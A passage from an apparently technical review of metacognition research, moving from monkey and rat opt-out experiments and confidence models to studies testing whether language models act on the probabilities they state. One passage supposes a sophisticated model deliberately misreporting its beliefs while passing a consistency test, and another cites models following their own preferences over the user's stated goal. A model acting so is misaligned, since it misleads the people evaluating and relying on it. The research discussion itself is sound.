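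Hampton objects that the dolphin may simply have learned that tones in a certain range lead to bad outcomes. He distinguishes between *public* mechanisms, which use information that an onlooker could also have, and *private* ones, which depend on privileged access. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you think of your training and of what six-year-olds ask, and your friend could judge as well as you. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, which your colleague cannot do for you.

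The pitch of a tone is one public cue. Another is the animal's own behaviour. Animals often hesitate when they don't know the answer, so an animal could learn to decline whenever it has been hesitating. Hampton's remaining public mechanism doesn't need a cue, because when the answer paddles and the opt-out paddle are available together, an animal with no strong tendency to press either answer is more likely to press the opt-out paddle.

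Smith and colleagues removed the first kind of cue in a 1998 study, in which monkeys saw four shapes one after another and then had to indicate whether a test shape had been among them. The monkeys remembered the first and last shapes best and declined more often when the test shape came from the middle. A test shape's appearance did not reveal its place in the list, so it could not have guided the monkeys' choices. But they could decline only once the test shape was in view, so hesitation or competing responses could still explain those choices. One of the two monkeys, Baker, also declined most often on shapes that had not been in the list, even though he was very accurate on those. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to answer on such trials, since his slowness may have guided him.

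Hampton's own experiment did better on all three counts. The monkeys saw new images every day, and they decided before the test images appeared, so they had nothing to hesitate over yet and no answer competing with the decision. Hampton still sees one possible gap. A monkey might recognise from its posture or general arousal that it had been inattentive, though this would explain the trials without a sample only if the sample itself triggered the attentive state. By elimination, he tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation, which is more cautious than the title of his 2001 paper.

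### Degrees of belief instead of beliefs about belief

An animal's degree of belief is itself private, so first-order beliefs could still explain its choice even if public cues don't. In 2008, the philosopher Peter Carruthers reviewed the evidence that animals monitor their uncertainty, look for information they lack and know whether they remember something. He argued that first-order beliefs and desires could explain all of it, as long as they come in degrees.

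Suppose one of Hampton's monkeys values the certain food at 60% of its favourite. If the monkey believes to degree 0.9 that the sample was a parrot, the test is worth 0.9 of the favourite food, so it takes the test. If a long delay has weakened that belief to 0.4, the certain food is worth more, so it declines. If there was no sample, it has no reason to favour any of the four images, so the test is worth only 0.25 and it declines again. (It may also have noticed that no image appeared, which is a fact about the world.) The monkey can make all of these choices without a belief about what it believes or remembers.

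The same reasoning applies to a test that Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter gave to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. An experimenter hid food in one of several tubes. The subjects usually chose at once if they had seen where it went, and bent down to look through the tubes if they had not. They may have looked because they knew that they were ignorant, but simply having no strong belief about where the food was would also have given them a good reason to look.

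One reply to Carruthers is that Hampton's monkeys coped with new images, new delays and missing samples. This is good evidence against learned cues, but the strength of a belief about the sample would vary in the same way. Another reply is that the monkeys were judging themselves, because they were judging how they would do on a test that had not yet begun. But a monkey can expect that touching the parrot will bring food without thinking about its own memory. A better reply would have to identify behaviour or brain activity that the strength of a first-order belief would not produce.

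### How evidence alone produces the choice

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions based on noisy evidence, shows how much a first-order account can explain. Suppose a subject has to say whether a pattern of dots is moving right or left, and both are equally likely. Its evidence on a given trial is a single number *x*, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is +1 if the dots are moving right and −1 if they are moving left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are moving right is

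P(right | *x*) = exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2) / [exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2) + exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*))

The subject answers "right" if *x* is positive and "left" if it is negative. Its chance of being correct is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−2|*x*|)), which is 0.5 when *x* is zero and rises towards 1 as *x* moves away from zero.

Now suppose the subject can decline the test for a guaranteed reward worth 0.8 of the prize. It should decline when its chance of being correct is below 0.8, which means exp(−2|*x*|) is above 1/4, or |*x*| is below (ln 4)/2 ≈ 0.69. A subject that follows this rule declines a third of the tests. It gets 84% right when it has to answer every time and 93% right on the tests it chooses to take. Its average reward rises from 0.84 of the prize to 0.89.

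On harder trials, such as those with a longer delay, the two means are closer to zero. The subject does not know which trials are hard, so it keeps the same threshold of 0.69.

| Mean of the evidence | Tests declined | Correct when forced | Correct when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 33% | 84% | 93% |
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 46% | 69% | 78% |
| 0 (no signal) | 51% | 50% | 50% |

Like Hampton's monkeys, the subject declines harder tests more often and does better on the tests it takes. It matches the monkeys less well when there is no signal, because it mistakes noise for evidence and declines only half the time, whereas the monkeys declined the great majority of the time. A subject that could tell there was nothing to remember would always decline.

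The calculation uses the subject's probability of being correct. Once the subject has chosen "right", this equals its probability that the dots are moving right, so it can get the number by judging the dots, without forming a belief about itself. People can likewise say whether they believe there will be a war by thinking about armies. An opt-out test that shows only the pattern in the table therefore cannot establish that a monkey or a language model has a higher-order belief.

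### Confidence in the brain

Neural recordings can help show what an animal's confidence depends on. Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, recorded from neurons in rats trained to sort odours into two categories. They varied how sure the rats could be by changing how close an odour was to the boundary between the categories. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, cite this among several studies that found signs of confidence in the prefrontal cortex and connected regions.

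They also describe how confidence in such experiments typically rises with stronger evidence on trials where the subject is right but *falls* on trials where it is wrong. This is hard to explain if a rat has only learned which odours tend to bring little reward, because the odour is the same whether the rat then gets it right or wrong.

Carruthers's explanation is consistent with this pattern, though. In the dot example, moving the means from ±0.5 to ±1 raises the average size of *x* from 1.01 to 1.29 on correct trials and lowers it from 0.64 to 0.53 on errors. When the dots are clearly moving right, evidence that points left is rare and usually weak. Fleming and Daw show that a first-order model and two more complicated ones all produce this pattern, so it does not distinguish between them.

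Experiments that interfere with the brain give stronger evidence. Fleming and Daw describe one in which Komura and colleagues inactivated neurons in the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The monkeys opted out more often but judged the direction as accurately as before. Inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex in rats had similar effects.

Such results show that opting out depends partly on something that doesn't affect the answer. But a subject with only first-order beliefs could behave the same way if the drug made it more cautious. In the dot example, for instance, raising the threshold from 0.69 to 1 makes the subject decline 48% of tests instead of 33%, while it still gets 84% of the forced ones right. The drug might also have added noise to the evidence used in the opt-out decision. The answer and the confidence would then be based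 on different evidence, which the simplest first-order model leaves out.

### Judging one's own answer as if it were someone else's

Fleming and Daw compare three models of how a subject arrives at its confidence. The models differ in how the evidence behind the subject's answer, *A*, relates to the evidence behind its confidence, *C*. In the *first-order* model, *A* and *C* are the same. In the *post-decisional* model, *C* is *A* plus further evidence that arrives after the answer, as when someone presses a key and keeps thinking about what they saw.

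In the *second-order* model, *A* and *C* are separate but correlated samples of evidence. The subject has no direct access to *A* when it rates its confidence. It knows *C* and which answer it gave, and has some idea of how reliable its answers are and how closely *A* and *C* tend to agree. From these it infers what *A* may have been and how likely its answer is to be correct. Fleming and Daw point out that judging someone else's answer takes the same calculation. If you and a colleague both glimpse the dots and she presses "right", you judge her answer by combining what you saw with her choice and what you know of her eyesight.

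In symbols, with *d* for the true direction,

P(*d* | *C*, answer) ∝ P(*d* | *C*) × P(answer | *C*, *d*)

The last term is what the subject learns from its own act. Suppose that *A* and *C* each have a variance of 1 and means of ±1, as before, and a correlation of 0.5. The subject has pressed "right", but *C* is −1, which points left. Going by *C* alone, the probability that the dots are moving right is 0.119. But with *C* at −1, the subject would press "right" half the time if the dots were moving right and only 12.4% of the time if they were moving left. Its confidence in its answer is therefore

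0.119 × 0.5 / (0.119 × 0.5 + 0.881 × 0.124) ≈ 0.35

A subject whose confidence is below 0.5 thinks it has probably made a mistake. This cannot happen in the first-order model, because any evidence strong enough to push confidence that low would also have changed the answer. The post-decisional model allows it, since later evidence may contradict the earlier evidence. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* reports that the human brain continues to accumulate evidence after a decision, even when there is nothing more to see, and that this feeds into people's judgements of whether they were right. Confidence below 0.5 therefore counts against the simplest first-order model, but it can come from reconsidering the dots.

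The second-order model differs in that the act itself changes the subject's estimate of which way the dots were moving. In the example, pressing "right" raised the probability that they were moving right from 0.119 to 0.35. If *C* were exactly 0, the press would raise it from 0.5 to 0.72, because the subject knows that its answers are usually right. In the post-decisional model, the press makes no difference, because *C* already includes all the evidence that led to the press.

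Fleming and Daw predict that people who rate their confidence after answering, rather than before, should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and less confident overall. They found support in an experiment on anagrams by Siedlecka and colleagues. Participants who answered first rated themselves more accurately and were somewhat less confident, though the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* later reported two experiments in which confidence tracked accuracy better when people had information about their own action, though overall confidence fell in only one. Fleming also worked on a study that applied a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. When the pulse conflicted with the movement a participant made, it lowered their confidence in correct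 answers without affecting how often they were correct.

These results favour the second-order model but do not prove it. Kvam and colleagues also found that people's confidence was less extreme and more accurate when they had first made a choice. In their study, however, the dots stayed visible after the choice, and they explained the effect as the choice interfering with how people took in the later evidence. According to Fleming and Daw, even a person who only accumulates evidence may have reason to consult the choice if the earlier evidence has faded from memory and only the choice remains.

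Researchers can sometimes test the first-order explanation directly by fitting both kinds of model to the same data. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* did this for people's ratings of how much control they had over what they saw. The ratings depended on how noisy the image was. A model in which people take no account of the noise in their own perception could also produce this dependence, and the paper concludes that the ratings did not involve metacognition.

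Opt-out tests have difficulty distinguishing the models. Hampton's monkeys decided whether to take the test before they gave an answer, which ruled out hesitation as a cue but also left them with no answer to reconsider and no act that could affect their confidence. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys answer first and then bet many or few tokens on having been right, before they learned the result. The monkeys bet more after correct answers. This design could reveal an effect of answering on confidence, but the monkeys could also use their own response times as a cue, and Hampton notes that slow answers tended to go with small bets. A small bet also does not show confidence below one half. Testing for that would require an option with a larger reward if the monkey's answer was wrong, such as a chance to switch.

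### What meta-*d*′ measures

Many studies of confidence report a single figure called meta-*d*′. It builds on *d*′, which measures how well a subject can tell two things apart. *d*′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the means of the two distributions of evidence, so it is 2 in the dot example. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a subject's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. It differs from bias, the tendency to be over- or underconfident. Someone who gives every answer 90% confidence may be right 90% of the time and still not know which answers are wrong.

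Sensitivity is hard to compare between subjects because it normally improves as the task gets easier for them. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau therefore expressed it in the units of *d*′. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal first-order subject would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the real subject's confidence does. Someone with a *d*′ of 2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.2 sees the dots well, but their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal subject with a *d*′ of 1.2. The ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′, here 0.6, measures metacognitive *efficiency*, which *Skill and self-knowledge* describes as the quality of metacognitive processing itself.

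That description can mislead. If the subject that opts out when |*x*| is below 0.69 reports |*x*| as its confidence, it has a ratio of 1, yet it does no separate metacognitive processing. A ratio near 1 shows only that little information was lost between the answer and the rating. A ratio above 1 shows that the confidence rating used information that the answer did not. Maniscalco and Lau suspected that such values were measurement artefacts, but Fleming and Daw often see them in real data and show that they arise naturally when a subject detects its own errors. Further thought about the dots can also produce them, without any representation of the subject's own decision.

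A low ratio doesn't count against second-order processing either, because a subject can make the inference about itself that researchers are looking for and still have a poor meta-*d*′. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, sensitivity falls when *C* becomes noisier. It also falls when *C* becomes more closely correlated with *A*, because a subject whose confidence rests on the same evidence as its answer is less likely to notice a mistake.

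### From a second-order computation to a belief about a belief

Fleming and Daw's second-order model is second-order in the sense used here, because the subject represents its own decision and the evidence that may have produced it. But the quantity the subject infers, *A*, is evidence about dots. The subject can reach 0.35 without representing itself as *believing* that the dots are moving right, and without having a concept of belief. The same calculation works for a colleague's answer, so it needn't involve any special knowledge of oneself.

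The model does allow a subject to be wrong about how well it performs, which is different from being wrong about what it believes. The subject may overestimate how reliable its answers are, or misjudge how closely *A* and *C* agree. Fleming and Daw show that errors like these can produce the kinds of over- and underconfidence found in experiments.

A simpler mechanism can also produce similar behaviour. Fleming and Daw discuss a model of error detection by Clay Holroyd and colleagues, in which a network learns from rewards that certain actions go badly in certain situations. If it then presses "right" when its evidence points left, it detects an error. Its evaluation depends on both the evidence and the act, as in the second-order model, but it uses learned associations and doesn't infer what led to the act. Fleming and Daw's model specifies what a subject computes but not how, so behaviour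 that fits the model could come from a mechanism like Holroyd's.

If a monkey believed that it was unsure, that belief should affect more than one kind of choice, much as Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of uniformity and use require. The monkey might look again when it could and bet less when it couldn't, even in tasks it had not met before. Kornell and colleagues partly tested this by training monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, then giving them a memory task. The monkeys bet sensibly there too, so they could not simply have learned which images they tended to get wrong. But slow answers are more often wrong in both kinds of task, so a monkey that had only learned to bet less after answering slowly would have done just as well in the memory task.

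## Medical diagnoses: is the stated probability the one behind the choice?

A language model can decline to answer, as Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test, but unlike them it can also state how sure it is as a number. Researchers can therefore check whether its choices are based on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical cases. The researchers described a patient to a model and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate session, they gave the model the same description and had it diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

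A model's *elicited probability* is the number it gives when asked how likely something is. Separate sessions for the question and the choice matter because people sometimes act differently after stating a belief. A new session doesn't include the number the model gave earlier, so the model can't reread it and make its choice match.

How a model should act on a 30% risk of heart disease depends on how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. Ramsey's method infers this weighting by varying the prizes, but it works only if the prizes matter to the system. Yamin and colleagues assume nothing about the model's goals. They ask whether any roughly rational agent could have made the same choices if the elicited probabilities were its real degrees of belief.

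### A roughly rational agent

The textbook rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much it values an outcome. Language models are less regular than this, partly because they sample their outputs at random. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a looser standard from economics, *perturbed utility maximisation*. The agent chooses a mix of probabilities for its actions, such as diagnosing 60% of the time and deferring 40%. It favours mixes with high expected utility, but each mix also has a cost, and it settles on the one with the best balance:

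*q*(*x*) = the mix λ that maximises Σₐ λₐ [Σ_θ P(θ | *x*) *u*(*a*, θ)] − *C*(λ)

Here *x* is the patient's description, θ is whether the patient is ill, and P(θ | *x*) is the agent's degree of belief. The agent takes action *a* with probability λₐ and gets utility *u*(*a*, θ) when the truth is θ. The cost *C* is strictly convex, which guarantees a single best mix of actions.

One choice of *C* gives the logit rule, which economists often use to model people's decisions. If the only options are to treat or not, the agent treats a patient with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*D*)), where *D* is the expected advantage of treating. Suppose treating is worth 4 more than not treating if the patient is ill, and 1 less if the patient is not ill. At a 30% risk of illness, *D* is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent treats 62% of the time. At a 10% risk, *D* is −0.5 and it treats 38% of the time. Another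 choice of *C* penalises departures from a default way of acting, much as developers do when they train language models.

Under the definition, utility may depend on the action and the illness, but not on the description. Otherwise an agent could just like diagnosing men over 70, and any pattern of choices would count as rational without any belief about illness.

### Two conditions on number and choice

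Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill. It treats 40 of them, of whom 20 are ill, and leaves 60 untreated, of whom 10 are ill. The model's stated probabilities are well *calibrated*, meaning that things it rates at 30% happen 30% of the time, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But half of the treated patients are ill, compared with only a sixth of the untreated ones.

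An agent that saw no difference in risk between these patients might still treat 40 of them, perhaps at random. About 12 of those 40 would then be ill, and the chance of 20 or more being ill would be only about four in 10,000. The model's choices must have depended on something about the patients that its stated probability didn't reflect. Its goals can't explain this, because they could affect how many of these patients it treats but not whether it picks out the ones who are ill.

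Yamin and colleagues' condition of *conditional independence* rules out such cases. Once we know the elicited probability, the action must carry no further information about the outcome:

*a* ⊥ θ | P_E(θ | *x*)

where P_E is the elicited probability.

The other condition, *cyclic monotonicity*, requires choices to shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises. For each action, let *d*ₐ be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. Suppose the agent chooses mix *q* at probability *p* and mix *q*′ at a higher probability *p*′. Each mix must do at least as well as the other at the probability where the agent chose it. Adding these two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

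(*p*′ − *p*) Σₐ (*q*′ₐ − *q*ₐ) *d*ₐ ≥ 0

So as the probability rises, the average *d* of the agent's actions cannot fall, though deferral can become more common and then less common. Say *d* is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out. Suppose a model diagnoses 10% of low-risk patients and defers on 20%, which gives an average of 0.2. If it diagnoses 40% of medium-risk patients and defers on 40%, the average for that group is 0.6. If it diagnoses 80% of high-risk patients and defers on 10%, the average is 0.85.

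The researchers don't know the real values of *d*, so they sort the patients into five groups by elicited probability and search for values under which the average increases from each group to the next. The model's score is the smallest of these increases under the best values they can find. A positive score means the average always increases (strict monotonicity), zero means it never falls but does not always increase when the choices change, and a negative score means no values of *d* prevent it from falling at least once.

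### What passing both tests would show

Neither condition is enough by itself. For example, an agent that picks its numbers and actions at random satisfies conditional independence, even though its numbers don't influence its actions. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions if and only if there is a perturbed utility maximiser that holds the elicited probabilities as its degrees of belief and produces exactly the same pattern of numbers, choices and outcomes. To prove that the conditions are sufficient, they relax the definition slightly so that the agent may have several equally good mixes.

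The result also limits what anyone can learn without looking inside the model or assuming something about its goals. A model might always report half its degree of belief, and diagnose whenever the real figure is above 40%. An observer would see it diagnose whenever it reports more than 20%. Its choices add no information to the reported number, since doubling that number gives the belief, and it diagnoses at higher reported numbers rather than lower ones, as it should. The model therefore passes, and the observer concludes that it is unusually worried about missing an illness. This is the joint problem of belief and desire again, and data from more patients would not solve it. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. They describe a pass as closer to a failure to refute the report than to proof that the model believes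 it.

### What the models did

Yamin and colleagues used four tasks. They took descriptions for heart disease from hospital records and for diabetes from a US telephone survey. For fever and colic in children, they used statistical models that a paediatric expert had built. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with either minimal reasoning or a lot. Each model saw 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

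All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of conditional independence. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted whether each patient was ill from the elicited probability alone, then from the probability and the model's choice together. In the 100-patient example, adding the choice reduces the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.183, or 13%. The table gives the corresponding averages for the real models.

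| Model | Reduction in error from adding the choice | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

So the stronger models' stated probabilities left out fairly little on average, though heart disease was an exception, with a 16% reduction in error across the four models. All 16 combinations produced rejections, but the reduction in error was clearly above zero in only 8, and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on fever, knowing the choice did not help at all. I would trust the average reductions more than the count of rejections.

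Miscalibration does not seem to be the cause. When Yamin and colleagues adjusted the elicited probabilities to match how often patients were ill, the dependence remained and often grew. That makes sense, because any two patients with the same elicited probability also get the same adjusted probability, so the adjustment can't separate them.

Random variation in the stated probabilities could explain part of the result. When the researchers repeated a question, a model's answers typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1. A model with degrees of belief of 0.2 and 0.4 about two patients might report 0.3 for both in one session. Its choices in another session could still distinguish the patients, even though it was not hiding anything. A latent-belief model accounts for this variation by estimating a single degree of belief from many answers.

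Strict monotonicity held in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with the weaker condition that choices never move the wrong way, and one, Llama on fever, was a small but clear violation. No model passed the strict version on diabetes. Llama on colic had the highest monotonicity score, but on one of the two measures its choices there also revealed the most beyond its stated probabilities. A model's choices can therefore be guided by its stated probability and still depend on much that the probability leaves out.

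The choices in this study were also much like reports. The prompt set no penalties for wrong answers and prescribed no treatment. It asked whether the model could decide, and then which answer it would give if it had to, with "Yes" meaning that the patient was *likely* to have the illness. A probability that agrees with such an answer is weaker evidence of belief than one that agrees with a decision to operate.

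### Numbers that do not add up

A model can act consistently on probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose it gives a patient of unknown age a 30% risk of diabetes. It also says that the patient is equally likely to be under or over 65, with a risk of 10% if under and 30% if over. These answers imply an overall risk of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, not 30%. In general, for any unknown attribute *z*,

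P(θ | *x*) = Σ_z P(θ | *x*, *z*) P(*z* | *x*)

Yamin and colleagues measured how far the models departed from this rule. The departures were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the real frequencies, and no model was consistently the best. Doing well on the tests of choice did not guarantee doing well here. For example, a model could always be more likely to diagnose when it reports a higher risk, even though its reports break the rules of probability. A model can therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use without meeting their standard of coherence.

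If someone bets at incoherent probabilities, a trader can combine bets at those odds and profit whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured this profit for forecasts of share prices. With one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, it averaged about 0.2% of the money staked and reached at least 1% in 6 of 100 sets of forecasts. The amounts are small, but larger than rounding could produce.

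### Betting against one's own forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger conflicts between what models reported and what they chose. They asked seven models about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet up to $100. In the prompt, they told the models what to maximise and stressed that bets should be in line with the models' beliefs.

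The models could mostly handle the arithmetic. In a warm-up, they bet on a fair coin when market prices implied only a 25% chance of heads. A bettor who wants the most money on average should put all $100 on heads, since each dollar bet returns $4 if the coin lands heads. A more cautious bettor, who maximises the logarithm of wealth, should stake (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or a third of the money. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models got this exactly right, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

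On real questions, however, each model bet on the side its elicited probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. The models could see the market's probability only when they bet, but this new evidence does not easily explain the results. If a model's probability is 70% and the market's is 50%, moving partway towards the market should make the model bet less, not switch sides.

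The bets were not random either, since a model's choice of side under one goal matched its choice under the other about 90% of the time. Something consistent was guiding them, but it wasn't the probability that Pal and colleagues had elicited. The models may not have adopted the goal in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of the user's. Yamin and colleagues' medical test would still work if models did this, but a test that computes the best bet from a stated goal would not.

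Pal and colleagues also let models look up the answers to trivia questions if they were unsure, and told models that their answers were wrong to see if they would back down. Models tended to search more and back down more when their confidence was low, but the link was only moderate, and in some cases almost absent. Better calibrated models were barely more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17 across all the experiments. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found models that gave informative confidence ratings but kept answering when the penalties for mistakes made it better to abstain.

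Newer models seem to act more consistently with the probabilities they state. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that conflicts such as giving an event a 60% chance but refusing a bet on it at 2:1 odds are much less common in the most capable models. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an invented currency on how other models would do on a set of questions. Qwen 3 Max Thinking mostly bet large amounts on easy cases and tiny amounts when it was unsure. But in one round it bet the minimum on every question, so its bets were not a steady measure of its confidence.

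### Hidden cards and hidden kings

If a model's choices reveal more than its stated probability does, the extra information must be somewhere in the model. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for it in games where players have to work out something hidden, such as an opponent's card or strategy. They trained probes on three open models' activations from just before each move, and also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' reports in four of five comparisons.

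To test whether the models used this information, Sobotka and colleagues applied *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. They steered the models towards a different belief about the opponent, then checked whether the models' moves became more like those they made when that belief was true. In simple two-choice games this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one model did no better than chance.

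Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves more, but did not reliably earn them more points. One reason for the weak link was a bias towards whichever action came first in the prompt. Llama 3.1 often gave the best reply to the opponent a probability above 0.9 when it was listed first, but a much lower one when it was listed second.

Joshi's game is a version of chess in which each player can secretly make a different piece the "Regent", and capturing the opponent's Regent wins. On every turn, the model gives its move and, in the same response, its probabilities for where the opponent's Regent is. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports 62 cases in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece that it had given more than a 50% chance of being the Regent. It was right once. This shows that the model's stated beliefs were poorly calibrated, but it doesn't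 measure whether its moves fit those beliefs. Finding the Regent may have been close to impossible, since no predictor Joshi tried reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces.

Joshi checked whether the model's moves fit its stated beliefs by looking at 91 captures where it had named at least two possible squares. In 73.6% of them, the model captured on a square it had not named, which is about the rate expected if its captures were unrelated to its stated beliefs. But chess moves serve too many purposes to be a clean test of one belief. Players also capture pieces because they are valuable or undefended, so a capture on an unnamed square may be sensible. In one game, the model took a piece for ordinary tactical reasons, though it had given that piece no chance of being the Regent, and won because the piece was the Regent.

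Separating such purposes takes a model of what the agent wants. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried this with an open model that had to find a key and a door in a small grid. They decoded its belief about its position with probes and estimated from its moves how much it valued each position. They then divided the value it lost on each move into two parts:

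expected loss = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

The *belief–action gap* is how much worse the move was than the best one given the decoded belief. The rest of the move's shortfall is what the agent would gain by knowing exactly where it was. When the model reasoned before moving, the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, although the decoded belief became less precise. Reasoning therefore seemed to make the moves fit the belief better without improving the belief. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent gap may be error in the estimated values, and this error may have been smaller after reasoning.

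### Training models to act on their numbers

Developers can also train a model so that its number and its choice agree. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with six small open models and cases from 20 datasets. One case concerns a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is worthwhile if the risk is above

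*p*\* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 100 / 1,100 ≈ 9%

Before training, when the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. With only two options, random choices would contradict it half the time. Their probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence was the same. Because the probabilities changed with the stakes, they look more like what Friedman and Duede call acceptance than like belief.

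The researchers then trained each model on its own probability, averaged over five answers given before it saw any costs, and on the action that probability implied. They did not use the real outcomes. Contradictions became less common for all six models, including on subjects they had not trained on. Models that learned to write out the calculation did best, and three of them made errors in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions of the costs. When the costs were described in new ways, models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases, and some of the models that wrote out the calculation did worse than before training. For models trained to answer directly, the shift caused by mentioning costs fell to between 0.02 and 0.12.

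The researchers also withheld some of the costs, so that no decision could be justified. Before training, the models that answered directly were only 11% to 43% accurate at identifying which costs, if any, were missing. After training, they were at least 85% accurate.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues point out that their measures test coherence, not accuracy. Such training also changes what agreement between report and choice is evidence of. Without that training, a single belief behind both is a good explanation for the agreement, because nobody trained the model to produce it. A trained model may simply have learned to make the two agree. If it writes "20%" and then calculates what to do from that number, its choice does depend on the number. But it might act just as faithfully on a number unrelated to its other behaviour. After such training, agreement is stronger evidence that the model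 uses its stated number in that kind of task, and weaker evidence that the number was its degree of belief to begin with.

Training of this kind could make a model's choices worse. Suppose that, for the same 100 patients, a missed illness does 3 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment does 1. The model's original choices missed 10 illnesses and treated 20 patients unnecessarily, for a total harm of 10 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 50. The threshold for treating is 1/4, so a model trained to act on its stated probability of 30% would treat everyone, for a total harm of 70. It would now pass the test of conditional independence for these patients, but only because its choices no longer used the information missing from its stated probability.

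A better check on a trained model is whether the probability it states in one session predicts its choices in another, where it states no probability first and the choices are unlike those in its training. Yamin and colleagues already collect probabilities and choices in separate sessions in their medical test, and researchers could run that test on trained models with new kinds of action.

### Why these tests stop at first-order beliefs

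In the medical test, θ is whether a patient is ill. In the other studies it is an election result, a card or the position of a piece. The agent in Yamin and colleagues' proof has degrees of belief about θ and preferences about what happens, but it need not represent its own beliefs. Such an agent can reproduce any pattern that meets both conditions, so meeting them never requires a higher-order belief.

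A model can state one probability and act on another without having any beliefs about its own beliefs. It might report 30% and act on 50% because it is mistaken about what it believes, but also because training distorted its reports or because its answers vary from session to session.

Deferring seems more promising because the prompt asks whether the model can make a decision, but a model could defer whenever the risk of illness is neither high nor low, just as a monkey could decline a test when its belief about the sample was weak. Similarly, a model could use Pal and colleagues' search tool whenever no single answer seems likely enough. For stronger evidence of beliefs about beliefs, researchers need choices whose rewards depend on facts about the model itself, such as whether it can answer a question or what it answered before.

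## Sixteen questions per case: inferring one degree of belief from many answers

A model's stated probability can leave out things that its choices depend on. Both the stated probability and the choices are also noisy, since a model may answer differently when asked again. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder therefore ask a model sixteen questions about each case rather than treat any single answer as the belief. They estimate one hidden number, a *latent belief*, from some of the answers and check how well it predicts the rest. Exam boards similarly estimate a pupil's ability from many questions, none of which measures it exactly.

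### The statistical model

The hidden number, *z*, lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from case to case. Smolin and Wilder assume that *z* is the only thing connecting a model's answers about a case. Once *z* is fixed, whether the model accepts a bet on a patient being ill says nothing further about whether it will recommend a test. For each choice between acting and not acting, they assume that

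log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. Each question has its own *a* and *b*, which stay the same for every case. Because *b* must be positive, a higher *z* always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of *z* equal −*a*/*b*, so this point is its decision threshold, and *b* determines how sharply its behaviour changes there.

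Suppose the threshold is at *z* = 0.2. If *b* is 2, the model acts 75% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1. If *b* is 10, these figures become 99.5% and 0.03%, so the model behaves almost as if it followed a fixed rule.

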